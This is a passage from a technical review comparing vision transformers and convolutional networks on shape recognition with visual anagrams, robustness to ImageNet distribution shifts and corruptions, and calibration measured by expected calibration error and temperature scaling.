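Doshi and colleagues used visual anagrams to test directly whether a network recognises an object from the arrangement of its parts, which neither cue conflicts nor shuffling does. They used an image generator to produce 16 square pieces that form, say, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Both pictures contain exactly the same pieces, so a network can't tell the wolf from the elephant by the pieces alone.

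The 72 pairs cover nine kinds of animal. A network's score is the share of pairs in which it labels both pictures correctly. Guessing would get one pair in 81 right. Unlike shape bias, this score doesn't rise merely because a network has become worse at recognising texture.

| Network | Family | Training | Pairs correct (of 72) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet (range of three) | convolutional | supervised | 1–4 | 1.4–5.5 |
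| ResNet-50 | convolutional | supervised | 12 | 16.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | supervised | 17 | 23.6 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | transformer | self-supervised | 44 | 61.1 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | transformer | image–text pairs | 56 | 77.8 |

Doshi and colleagues included BagNets to check for a shortcut. Rearranging the pieces creates new contours where they meet, and a network might recognise the animal from those. BagNets are ResNet-like networks whose features cover areas at most 9 to 33 pixels wide, depending on the version, so they can detect these contours but almost nothing beyond them. They score close to chance, which suggests that the shortcut doesn't work.

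The supervised ViT-B/16 beats ResNet-50 by only five pairs, about one standard error, so the difference could easily be chance. The ViT-B/16 trained with SigLIP, a method similar to CLIP, gets more than three times the score of the supervised one, a difference far too large to be chance, although the two have about the same ImageNet accuracy (75% and 76%).

Transformers with self-supervised or image–text training have the best scores. The image–text models that Doshi and colleagues list are all transformers, so one can't tell whether the architecture is also necessary or a convolutional network would benefit as much from the same training. A CLIP ConvNeXt would be the obvious convolutional model to add, especially since the largest one has the highest shape bias in Vishniakov and colleagues' table.

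The pictures may also favour networks trained on images from the web. They are paintings in black on a grey background, and these networks have probably seen more paintings than those trained on ImageNet. This familiarity could account for part of SigLIP's lead. Results on photographic anagrams would help show whether it does, if the generator can produce convincing ones.

Doshi and colleagues also tested how DINOv2 combines the pieces by switching off part of its self-attention in one layer at a time. The score collapsed when patches could attend only to neighbours one or two steps away, especially if the change was in a middle layer, but it hardly changed when they could attend only to more distant patches. The supervised ViT-B/16 depended much less on distant patches, although its self-attention gives it the same access to them.

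### Whether shape bias predicts robustness

Researchers care about shape bias partly because they expect it to make networks more robust. Rain or camera noise changes the texture of a cat more than its outline, so a network that relies on the outline should make fewer errors in those conditions. Geirhos and colleagues reported in their original paper that increasing shape bias improved both accuracy and robustness.

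Hesse and colleagues find that networks with a higher shape bias keep more of their accuracy on images from other domains. However, three of the five image sets used for that score are stylised pictures, line drawings of edges, and silhouettes, which have misleading texture or none. A network that prefers shape should do well on these almost by definition, so the correlation is weak evidence about robustness to anything else.

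Their comparisons of training methods are more useful because each looks at similar networks before and after a change. The table also includes their comparison of the two families. Its last two columns give the share of ordinary accuracy that the networks keep.

| Comparison | Shape bias | On corrupted images | On other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard → adversarial training | 0.29 → 0.72 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.60 → 0.63 |
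| Class labels → image–text training | 0.35 → 0.56 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 1.00 |
| Labelled → labelled and unlabelled images | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.58 → 0.45 | 0.59 → 0.59 |
| Convolutional networks → transformers | 0.29 → 0.32 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.54 → 0.62 |

All three training changes raised shape bias, but none improved accuracy on corrupted images. Adversarial training more than doubled shape bias with almost no effect on either kind of robustness. Each change also altered other things about the networks, which might have hidden a benefit of shape bias, but a strong general benefit should have appeared somewhere in the column for corruptions. The transformers are clearly more robust than the convolutional networks with almost the same shape bias, so a preference for shape probably doesn't explain their lead.

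Burgert and colleagues cite *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?* (Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2021) for the possibility that training on stylised images improves robustness for reasons unrelated to shape bias. They also cite *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) for the finding that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts how well a network generalises.

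Doshi and colleagues are more optimistic about shape itself. Across their 86 networks, robustness to noise has a correlation of 0.62 with shape bias and 0.81 with the anagram score. The difference is greater for dependence on the background, at 0.32 and 0.76. Stylised and adversarial training greatly raised shape bias but barely changed the anagram score, which suggests that these methods mostly teach a network to ignore texture. Recognising whole shapes may therefore help robustness, even though shape bias is a poor measure of that ability.

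The correlations can't show that better shape recognition makes networks more robust. The networks with the best anagram scores were also trained on far more images than ResNet-50, and the extra data could improve their robustness and their shape recognition separately. A direct test would raise one architecture's anagram score without giving it more data, then check whether its accuracy on noisy images also rose.

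## Accuracy on images unlike the training data

Researchers can directly measure a network's accuracy on unfamiliar images, whatever cues it uses. They usually do this with variants of ImageNet that keep the class labels but change the pictures, so a network trained on ImageNet can be tested without further training.

### What changes in each test set

Five variants appear in most comparisons of vision transformers and convolutional networks:

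- ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new photographs. Its makers repeated the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could, so this is the mildest shift.
- ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions of 200 of the classes, such as paintings, cartoons, toys and sculptures.
- ImageNet-Sketch has about 50,000 black-and-white drawings of all 1,000 classes.
- ImageNet-A has 7,500 unaltered photographs of 200 classes. Its makers kept only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.
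- ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and JPEG compression, to the ordinary validation photographs, each at five levels of severity.

Pinto and colleagues tested their 13 checkpoints on the first four. These are the results for five of them, with the common preprocessing:

| Network | ImageNet (%) | V2 (%) | R (%) | Sketch (%) | A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.5 | 75.4 | 62.5 | 48.6 | 52.6 |
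| Swin-B | 84.7 | 74.7 | 59.6 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| ViT-L/16 | 84.4 | 74.3 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 47.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.0 | 66.3 | 43.2 | 18.2 | 24.2 |
| BiT-R152x2 | 78.0 | 66.8 | 48.0 | 35.7 | 27.2 |

ConvNeXt-B has the highest accuracy on all four shifted sets. Its lead over Swin-B on ImageNet-R is about seven standard errors if the two scores are independent, so chance doesn't explain it. On ImageNet-V2 the lead is about one standard error.

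ViT-B/16 is as accurate as BiT-R152x2 on ordinary photographs but labels only half as many sketches correctly. ViT-L/16 does not show the same drop, so this looks like a weakness of one checkpoint rather than of vision transformers in general.

### Why ImageNet-A is unfair to ResNets

Suppose two networks each label 700 of 1,000 photographs correctly. Both are right on the same 600, and each is right on another 100 that the other gets wrong. On a test built from the first network's 300 mistakes, the first network scores 0% and the second scores 33%. A test built from the second network's mistakes would reverse the scores, although the networks are equally accurate on the original 1,000 photographs.

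Other ResNets tend to make mistakes similar to a ResNet-50's, so ImageNet-A puts BiT at a disadvantage too. ConvNeXt might also be at a slight disadvantage because Liu and colleagues developed it from a ResNet, but they changed so much that the effect is probably smaller than for BiT.

The fourfold lead over BiT that Paul and Chen reported in 2021 comes from this test, with ViT-L/16 and BiT-R101x3. Pinto and colleagues tested the same two designs. With the common preprocessing, ViT-L/16 scored 47.1% and BiT-R101x3 scored 27.1%. With the preprocessing recommended for each model, ViT-L/16 scored 46.4% and BiT-R101x3 scored 53.1%. Pinto and colleagues note that this change alone greatly weakens the effect of selecting photographs against ResNets. Because the choice of preprocessing can reverse the result, the comparison is poor evidence for either family.

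### Raw accuracy and expected accuracy

A network that is better on ordinary photographs is usually better on unusual ones too. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found a strong relationship between networks' accuracy on ImageNet and their accuracy on other datasets. Accuracy on unusual images therefore partly reflects how good a network is in general. A network is especially robust to such images only if it scores higher on them than its ImageNet accuracy predicts.

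Robustness is easiest to compare between two networks with the same ImageNet accuracy, because their predicted accuracy on new images is then the same. ViT-B/16, a transformer, and BiT-R152x2, a convolutional network, both score 78.0% on ImageNet. On ImageNet-R they score 43.2% and 48.0%, so the convolutional network is 4.9 points more robust (calculated before rounding).

When the ImageNet accuracies differ, one can fit a line through the results of many networks. For the 13 checkpoints, the line that fits best is roughly

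expected ImageNet-R accuracy = 2.15 × ImageNet accuracy − 121

with both accuracies in per cent. Each extra point on ImageNet goes with about two extra points on ImageNet-R. The line predicts 62.9% for ConvNeXt-B and 46.7% for ViT-B/16, a difference of 16.2 points. The actual difference is 19.3. So most of ConvNeXt-B's large lead is what one would expect from its higher ImageNet accuracy, and only about 3 points are left over.

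Even those 3 points depend on the BiT models. With the recommended preprocessing, BiT becomes much more accurate on ImageNet while gaining little on ImageNet-R, and the slope of the line rises from 2.15 to 3.2. ViT-B/16 then lies 7.9 points above the line instead of 3.6 below it, though its own scores have hardly changed. ConvNeXt-B is 2.6 points above, and all six BiT models are below. Thirteen networks are too few to fix the line, so it is safer to compare networks of similar accuracy directly. Four of them come close with the recommended preprocessing:

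| Network | ImageNet (%) | V2 (%) | R (%) | Sketch (%) | A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R152x2 | 84.2 | 73.5 | 51.0 | 37.0 | 53.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | 84.3 | 74.2 | 61.8 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| Swin-B | 84.8 | 75.1 | 59.8 | 45.4 | 49.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.5 | 75.4 | 62.5 | 48.6 | 52.6 |

BiT scores about 9 to 11 points below the other three networks on renditions and about as far below them on sketches, but it has the highest score on ImageNet-A. The other three are close together on renditions and sketches, and ConvNeXt-B's small leads there are about what its higher ImageNet accuracy would predict. The older convolutional design is therefore less accurate on drawings and paintings, but ConvNeXt doesn't share this weakness. ConvNeXt-B also has less than a third as many weights as ViT-L/16, so comparing networks of equal size would show a larger advantage for it.

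Hesse and colleagues use a simpler correction, dividing accuracy on the new images by ImageNet accuracy. On ImageNet-R with the common preprocessing, this relative accuracy is 0.73 for ConvNeXt-B, 0.70 for Swin-B, 0.62 for BiT-R152x2 and 0.55 for ViT-B/16.

Dividing by ImageNet accuracy removes only part of the effect of general accuracy. A network exactly on the first line above would have a relative accuracy of 0.60 if it scored 78% on ImageNet, and 0.73 if it scored 85.5%. The more accurate network would look more robust even though both did as expected. Across all 326 networks tested by Hesse and colleagues, relative accuracy on images from other domains has a rank correlation of 0.35 with ImageNet accuracy.

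Relative accuracy can also exceed 1, and one CLIP transformer reaches 1.04. Some of the test sets, such as the silhouettes, have only 16 broad classes, while the ImageNet score is based on 1,000. A value above 1 therefore doesn't mean that odd pictures are easier for the model than normal ones.

The best network for labelling sketches is the one with the highest raw accuracy on sketches, whatever the reason for that accuracy. Relative accuracy is more useful for judging whether a design contributes anything beyond being a good classifier.

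### How much pretraining adds

Pinto and colleagues also tested ConvNeXt and Swin-B checkpoints trained on ImageNet-1k alone. The table gives accuracy without and with ImageNet-21k pretraining, using the recommended preprocessing in both cases.

| Test set | ConvNeXt-B (%) | Swin-B (%) | ConvNeXt-B's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.7 → 85.5 | 83.1 → 84.8 | 0.7 → 0.7 |
| V2 | 73.7 → 75.4 | 72.1 → 75.1 | 1.6 → 0.4 |
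| R | 51.7 → 62.5 | 47.2 → 59.8 | 4.5 → 2.7 |
| Sketch | 38.3 → 48.6 | 32.6 → 45.4 | 5.7 → 3.2 |
| A | 35.8 → 52.6 | 34.4 → 49.9 | 1.4 → 2.8 |

Pretraining raises accuracy on ImageNet-R by 10.7 points for ConvNeXt-B and 12.6 for Swin-B. ConvNeXt-B leads by 4.5 points without pretraining and 2.7 with it. (With the common preprocessing, the pretrained Swin-B gains 12.4 points and trails by 2.8.) Pretraining on the larger dataset therefore matters much more here than the choice between the two designs. It also matters more than model size, since ConvNeXt-L has more than twice as many weights as ConvNeXt-B but is only 2.2 points more accurate without pretraining.

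Most of this benefit doesn't show up in ImageNet validation accuracy, which pretraining raises by less than two points for either network. Based on the two lines fitted earlier, ConvNeXt-B's 1.8-point rise should correspond to a gain of 4 to 6 points on ImageNet-R, but the actual gain is about twice that.

Pinto and colleagues compare only two designs here, which is little to generalise from, and they decline to rank the families on these results. They had few models to choose from because several designs perform poorly when trained from scratch on ImageNet-1k, and few people publish checkpoints trained that way. Pretraining also means more training in total, so the gains may not come entirely from the extra images. But the gains are large and similar in both designs, so they are unlikely to come from a peculiarity of one checkpoint.

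### Why the large comparisons disagree

The three broad comparisons reach different conclusions about accuracy under shift:

- Pinto and colleagues find ConvNeXt at least as accurate as the best transformers on renditions, sketches, new photographs and ImageNet-A.
- Vishniakov and colleagues find ViT and ConvNeXt about equal on average over seven test sets, both for the supervised pair and for the CLIP pair.
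- Hesse and colleagues find an average relative accuracy of 0.62 for transformers and 0.54 for convolutional networks.

The last result is unlikely to be due to chance. Given the spread of scores across the collection, the gap of 0.08 is about 2.6 standard errors for two groups of 46. If the repeated entries left only 23 distinct convolutional networks, the gap would still be about 2.1 standard errors.

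The difference between raw and relative accuracy can't explain why the second and third results disagree. Vishniakov and colleagues compared networks with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, and the two groups of Hesse and colleagues have the same average accuracy, so dividing by that accuracy doesn't change which side is ahead in either study.

The choice of convolutional networks probably matters more. Vishniakov and colleagues tested only ConvNeXt, while Hesse and colleagues also included RegNets and EfficientNetV2s in their convolutional group. That group's average can be low even if ConvNeXt does well.

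Some individual scores from Hesse and colleagues fit this explanation. ConvNeXtV2-B, a convolutional network, has a relative accuracy of 0.82, and SwinV2-B, a transformer, has 0.81. The two have almost the same number of weights, and both were pretrained on ImageNet-21k. EVA02-B, another transformer of that size, reaches 0.86. ConvNeXtV2-B and EVA02-B also had self-supervised pretraining, which SwinV2-B did not, so none of these pairs isolates the effect of architecture. Still, all three score far above both family averages, and the convolutional network scores between the two transformers.

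The test sets also differ. Hesse and colleagues used ImageNet-R, sketches, and the stylised pictures, edge drawings and silhouettes that favour networks biased towards shape. Vishniakov and colleagues used ImageNet-V2, -A, -C, -R and -Sketch, plus two others. One of those two, ImageNet-ReaL, is the ordinary validation photographs with better labels, so it involves hardly any shift from the training data. Including it in the average makes two networks of equal ImageNet accuracy look more alike.

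Hesse and colleagues also combine their five scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the fifth root. Equal proportional improvements therefore count equally, so going from 10% to 20% on a very hard set counts as much as going from 40% to 80% on an easier one. If the families were equal on four sets and transformers were twice as accurate on the fifth, the transformers' score would be 2^(1/5), or about 1.15, times as high, which is almost exactly the ratio of 0.62 to 0.54. The averages don't show whether this happened, but stylised pictures could plausibly produce a large proportional gap, since DeiT-S was about 1.6 times as accurate on them as ResNet-50 in the longer runs of Bai and colleagues. Separate scores for each test set would show whether transformers lead on all five.

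The results on pretraining are harder to reconcile. Hesse and colleagues find that pretraining on ImageNet-21k raises average relative accuracy from 0.61 to 0.69 for transformers but leaves it at 0.60 for convolutional networks. Pinto and colleagues, however, find that pretraining raises ConvNeXt-B's relative accuracy on ImageNet-R from 0.62 to 0.73, so more data can also make a convolutional network more robust, at least on some test sets.

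The setup of the comparison might have produced this result. The convolutional group replaces two ordinary ResNets with BiT versions, which changes the design and training recipe along with the data. The pretrained transformers seem to include EVA02, whose self-supervised pretraining could account for some of their gain. In a separate comparison by Hesse and colleagues, self-supervised pretraining followed by full fine-tuning raised relative accuracy from 0.58 to 0.73. It's also possible that pretraining helps convolutional networks with renditions and sketches but not with silhouettes and edge drawings.

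Before pretraining, the two groups are nearly level, at 0.60 and 0.61. They were not matched with each other, so these numbers can't replace the 0.54 and 0.62 of the family comparison. However, the convolutional average changes from 0.54 to 0.60 with a different selection of networks, and that difference is most of the gap between the families.

### Blur, noise and other corruptions

Corrupted images give transformers their best case. Paul and Chen measured mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, which scales a network's errors so that AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, scores 100. They report the following results, where lower is better:

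| Network or training method | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 |
| BiT-R101x3 | 58.3 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | 45.5 |
| Noisy Student | 28.3 |

ViT-L/16 clearly outperforms BiT with fewer weights. It even outperforms the ResNet-50 trained with two augmentation methods designed for this kind of test. In a second test at the highest severity, ViT does better than BiT on every corruption except changed contrast.

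The rest of the table gives less support to architecture as the explanation. The two augmentation methods lower ResNet-50's error by 23 points, while the gap between BiT and ViT is 13 points. The best result came from an EfficientNet, a convolutional network, trained with Noisy Student, a method that uses labelled and unlabelled images together. According to Pinto and colleagues, *RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) found that convolutional networks did better than transformers on natural shifts.

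Transformers still do better on corrupted images in newer averages. Their 7-point lead in Hesse and colleagues' family comparison is slightly larger than the gain from ImageNet-21k, which raises the share of ordinary accuracy that networks keep from 67% to 71% for convolutional networks and from 69% to 75% for transformers. For renditions, by contrast, training data matters far more than family. Bai and colleagues also found DeiT-S more robust to corruptions than a ResNet-50 trained with the same recipe, so training is less likely to explain the whole difference. The gap is small among the strongest recent networks, however, with the convolutional ConvNeXtV2-B keeping 79% of its ordinary accuracy and the transformers SwinV2-B and EVA02-B keeping 81%.

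One result about training looks wrong. Hesse and colleagues report that convolutional networks trained with the long recipes of Wightman and colleagues keep only 6% of their accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 50% for the usual versions. These networks score about 80% on ImageNet, so they would label only about 5% of the corrupted images correctly, even though the average includes the mildest level of each corruption. Bai and colleagues found that a longer and stronger recipe made ResNet-50 more robust to corruptions. A fault in the checkpoints or image preparation seems more likely than a real collapse. Accuracy on other domains also fell with these checkpoints, from 0.52 to 0.31, and that figure is equally suspect. A well-trained ResNet might therefore still come close to DeiT-S.

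### Changes of pose, size and position

An object can also look unfamiliar because of its pose or its distance from the camera. PUG-ImageNet tests this with photorealistic computer-generated scenes that vary pose, size, texture and other factors one at a time. Vishniakov and colleagues found ConvNeXt more accurate than ViT on nearly every factor, under both supervised and CLIP training. With the other model sizes included, ConvNeXt was more accurate in six of seven comparisons. This is the most consistent advantage for either family in their study, and the other two broad comparisons don't test this kind of shift.

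Supervised ConvNeXt did better than supervised ViT when the crop window was moved across ordinary photographs, when the picture was enlarged or shrunk, and when the resolution was changed. Moving the window did little harm to any network, but rescaling did more. ConvNeXt was more accurate at 336 pixels than at the 224 it normally receives. A convolutional network applies the same filters at any image size, while ViT's position vectors belong to a fixed grid and have to be interpolated for a larger one. That may explain part of the difference in the resolution test, though not the results on rendered scenes.

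### Both families trained on the same images

The CLIP models allow a cleaner comparison because both architectures learned from the same image-text data. The base-size pair had about equal average scores. For a larger pair trained on LAION-2B, Hesse and colleagues report a raw accuracy over their five test sets of 0.81 for ConvNeXt-L and 0.80 for ViT-L/14.

Of the two models, the table labels only the ViT as fine-tuned on ImageNet, which would make them less comparable. The label may be a mistake, since the table also gives it to a DINOv2 model whose name indicates that only its last layer was trained. Either way, the scores show no sign that self-attention helps when the data are the same.

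Changing the data has a larger effect. The same list includes ViT-L/14 models trained on four collections:

| Training data for ViT-L/14 | Accuracy on the shifted images |
|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 0.80 |
| DataComp-XL | 0.83 |
| DFN-2B | 0.84 |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 0.85 |

The spread is 5 points, compared with 1 point between the two architectures. MetaCLIP's collection has about a fifth as many pairs as LAION-2B but gives the best result, so the choice of images seems to matter as well as their number. (The list contains only the 15 most accurate models, so the full spread may be wider.)

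The web is full of sketches, cartoons and toys, and Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the large web collections used to train vision-language models contain pictures much like those in the test sets. Some of these models' high relative accuracy must therefore come from familiarity with such images. Hesse and colleagues argue that familiarity can't explain all of it, because vision-language models also beat other networks trained on similarly large datasets. The best vision-language model reaches a raw accuracy of 0.87, while the best self-supervised model without text reaches 0.79.

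CLIP loses its advantage on test sets that don't resemble web art. Vishniakov and colleagues found their supervised models more accurate than the CLIP models on most test sets; the exceptions were ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The supervised models were already 18 points more accurate on ImageNet itself and had been fine-tuned on its classes. Vishniakov and colleagues recommend supervised ConvNeXt for images fairly similar to ImageNet and CLIP models for images from a very different domain.

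Both CLIP architectures were trained on the same images, so overlap between the training and test images doesn't invalidate the comparison between them. A useful next comparison would be between the ConvNeXt and ViT models distilled from DINOv3, a self-supervised network that Meta released in 2025. These models all learned from the same teacher, so a difference between two of them with equal ImageNet accuracy would be easier to attribute to architecture.

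## Calibration and the detection of errors

A network that mislabels half of a set of sketches can still be useful if its confidence shows which labels to check. Vision transformers were at first thought to be better calibrated than convolutional networks. In newer results, two checkpoints of the same design can differ more in calibration than the two families do.

### Expected calibration error

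The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts a network's predictions into groups of similar confidence, often 15 of them, and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers:

ECE = Σ (n_g / n) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of predictions in group g and n is the total, so larger groups count for more. An invented network makes 100 predictions, in three groups:

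| Predictions | Average confidence (%) | Correct answers | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Share of predictions × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95 | 45 | 90 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 70 | 18 | 60 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 2.0 |

The ECE is 2.5 + 3.0 + 2.0 = 7.5%. This network is overconfident in the first two groups and underconfident in the third, but the ECE doesn't show this because the formula uses the absolute value of each gap.

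The result also depends on the grouping. If all 100 predictions formed a single group, the average confidence would be 76.5% and the accuracy 73%, for an ECE of only 3.5%. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, call this dependence a major limitation that also makes the measure sensitive to small test sets. The grouping matters less for the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, where none of Pinto and colleagues' results changed by more than 0.3 points when they used groups with equal numbers of predictions.

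A network can have a perfect ECE and still be of little use. Pinto and colleagues describe a test set with 70 negative and 30 positive cases, and a classifier that answers "negative" every time with 70% confidence. Its ECE is zero, yet it misses every positive case. Its confidence is the same for every answer, so nobody can use it to decide which answers to check.

For this reason many studies also report the Brier score. It is the squared difference between each class's predicted probability and the truth (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others), summed over the classes and averaged over the images. The classifier that always answers "negative" scores 0.42, while one that always gave the correct class a probability of 100% would score 0.

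### The early case for transformers

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the networks of that time were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. Depth, width, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and batch normalisation all affected calibration. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes the problem in networks such as ResNet as systematic overconfidence.

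The case for transformers comes mainly from *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), in which Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found the newest non-convolutional networks among the best calibrated and named architecture as a major factor. Hekler and colleagues add that these networks stayed better calibrated under distribution shift. The convolutional networks in the comparison were older designs such as ResNet, and Vishniakov and colleagues think this is why their own results with ConvNeXt differed. The general claim is still common. For example, *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) repeats, as background, that vision transformers are inherently better calibrated than convolutional networks.

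### Results for newer networks

Pinto and colleagues report the following calibration errors, in per cent, with the common preprocessing:

| Network | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 8.9 | 8.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 22.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 10.7 | 12.0 |
| Swin-B | 8.4 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| Swin-L | 5.5 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 8.7 | 6.2 |

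On ordinary ImageNet photographs, ViT-B/16 has a lower calibration error than ConvNeXt-B, while Swin-B has a much higher one. Both transformers use self-attention, so self-attention alone doesn't guarantee good calibration. On ImageNet-R the order is reversed, with Swin-B lowest and ViT-B/16 highest. The small difference between Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B could be due to chance, but the gap between those two and ViT-B/16 is too large for that.

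Underconfidence on ImageNet would explain why Swin-B is better calibrated on the paintings and toys in ImageNet-R than on the kind of photographs it was trained on. Its accuracy falls from 84.7% on ImageNet to 59.6% on ImageNet-R. If its average confidence on ImageNet was about 76%, that confidence only had to fall by 15 to 19 points to end up within about 2 points of the new accuracy.

Hekler and colleagues observed this pattern in ConvNeXt and in two newer transformers, BEiT and EVA. All three were underconfident on ImageNet, and their ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points on ImageNet-V2. On the same images, ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and a Swin that was not pretrained on the larger dataset, unlike the Swin in the table, whose calibration error fell. A network's low calibration error under shift can therefore be partly luck, if the network starts out underconfident and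 its accuracy then drops faster than its confidence.

Vishniakov and colleagues report these calibration errors, in per cent, for their supervised and CLIP models:

| Training and size | ConvNeXt, ImageNet | ViT, ImageNet | ConvNeXt, ImageNet-R | ViT, ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, small | 2.2 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| Supervised, base | 2.5 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Supervised, large | 2.9 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
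| Supervised, huge | 3.1 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| CLIP, base | 8.5 | 7.3 | 14.1 | 13.3 |
| CLIP, large | 1.7 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| CLIP, huge | 1.9 | 3.1 | 9.0 | 9.8 |

ConvNeXt has a lower calibration error than ViT in every pair except the base-size CLIP pair. The supervised pairs are closely matched in accuracy, so their results are good evidence that ConvNeXt is better calibrated than a ViT trained with the DeiT3 recipe.

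Overconfidence is less general among CLIP models than the base-size results suggest. The two larger pairs are about as well calibrated on ImageNet as the supervised networks, although they still do much worse on ImageNet-R. They were also trained on a larger collection of images, so their better calibration on ImageNet could come from either size or data. Data is a serious possibility because Hesse and colleagues report that earlier studies found CLIP fairly well calibrated when trained on OpenAI's original data and sometimes worse when trained on other collections.

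Three studies have now measured a ConvNeXt-B and a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. All six checkpoints had pretraining on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k.

| Study | ConvNeXt-B, ECE (%) | ViT-B/16, ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Vishniakov and colleagues | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Hekler and colleagues | 9.4 | 3.8 |

ViT is better calibrated in two of the studies and ConvNeXt in one. But the calibration error of ConvNeXt-B alone ranges from 2.5% to 9.4%, a larger gap than any of the three studies found between the families. The ConvNeXt-B that Hekler and colleagues tested has an accuracy of 86.2% instead of 85.5%, so they probably used a different checkpoint or image size. A comparison of one checkpoint from each family could therefore favor either one.

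Averaging over many networks should reduce this problem. When Hesse and colleagues do this, the average calibration error is 0.0048 for convolutional networks and 0.0046 for transformers, a small difference that is not significant. These numbers are much smaller than the others because they are geometric means of the ECE and a second measure, the adaptive calibration error. The second measure covers the predicted probabilities for all 1,000 classes, and most of these probabilities are close to zero and can't be far wrong. For example, an ECE of 3% and an adaptive error of 0.07% would combine to 0.0046.

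Pretraining has a clearer effect. In the same study, pretraining on ImageNet-21k lowers the average error from 0.0048 to 0.0026 for convolutional networks and from 0.0046 to 0.0027 for transformers, and both changes are significant at the strictest threshold. Pinto and colleagues find that pretraining also helps under distribution shift, lowering the ECE on ImageNet-R from 8.2% to 2.6% for ConvNeXt-B and from 8.7% to 2.1% for Swin-B. But it raises Swin-B's ECE on ordinary photographs from 5.1% to 8.5%.

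Older convolutional networks can also be well calibrated. Hesse and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.0021 for a plain ResNet-50, less than half the average for either family. Their comparison of the families excludes networks this old.

### How training raises or lowers confidence

In ordinary training, the target for each image is 100% for the correct class and zero for the others. Even after a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce its training loss by raising its confidence in those labels toward 100%. Its accuracy on new images doesn't necessarily rise with its confidence, so training for a long time with these targets tends to produce overconfidence.

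Label smoothing changes the target. With C classes and a smoothing strength λ, the new target for each class is

new target = (1 − λ) × old target + λ / C

With 1,000 classes and λ = 0.1, label smoothing sets a target of 90.01% for the correct class and 0.01% for every other class. If a network matched these targets as well as possible and was right about 98% of the time on a group of easy images, its confidence on them would be only about 88%. Label smoothing can therefore correct overconfidence, or make a well calibrated network underconfident.

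Augmentation that mixes images has a similar effect. If Mixup blends 70% of a cat picture with 30% of an elephant picture, the target is 70% cat and 30% elephant. CutMix sets the target by the area each picture covers. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* cites earlier work in which Mixup substantially improved calibration, because it encourages high confidence only for examples that are easy to tell apart. But when most training pictures are blends, few have a target of 100%, and the network may be underconfident on the unmixed photographs in the test set.

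Smoothed and mixed targets also limit how confident a model can become with longer training, which may be why studies of training length disagree. According to Hesse and colleagues, Minderer and colleagues found in 2021 that longer training increased the calibration error of BiT models. Hesse and colleagues found lower errors with the longer versions of Wightman and colleagues' ResNet-50 recipes. The average error was 0.0048 after 100 passes through the training data, 0.0026 after 300 and 0.0030 after 600, compared with 0.0044 for the usual training. These recipes also change the augmentation and the objective, so they differ from the usual training in more than length.

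Hekler and colleagues list augmentation, regularisation, architecture and pretraining among the possible causes of underconfidence in newer networks, but didn't test them separately. When they fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on images of skin lesions, the unusual pattern disappeared, and calibration error again rose as corruptions made the images harder. Because the architectures had not changed, they attribute the pattern to training, especially pretraining on large numbers of similar images.

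### Temperature scaling

A user can also correct a network's confidence after training. The simplest method is temperature scaling, which divides all its scores by one number T, the temperature, before softmax turns them into percentages. Suppose the scores for three classes are 4, 2 and 0. Without scaling, the top class gets 86.7%. With T = 2, the scores become 2, 1 and 0, and the top class gets 66.5%. With T = 0.5, it gets 98.2%.

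A temperature above 1 corrects overconfidence, and one below 1 corrects underconfidence. The user picks the temperature T that makes the correct labels of held-out images as probable as possible. The largest score stays the largest, so the network's labels and accuracy don't change. Guo and colleagues found this method surprisingly effective on most datasets, although it has only one number to adjust.

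A single temperature makes all predictions more confident or all of them less confident, so it can't fully correct the invented network with 100 predictions. Lowering the network's confidence would improve calibration in the first two groups but worsen it in the third.

### Whether a difference between the families survives correction

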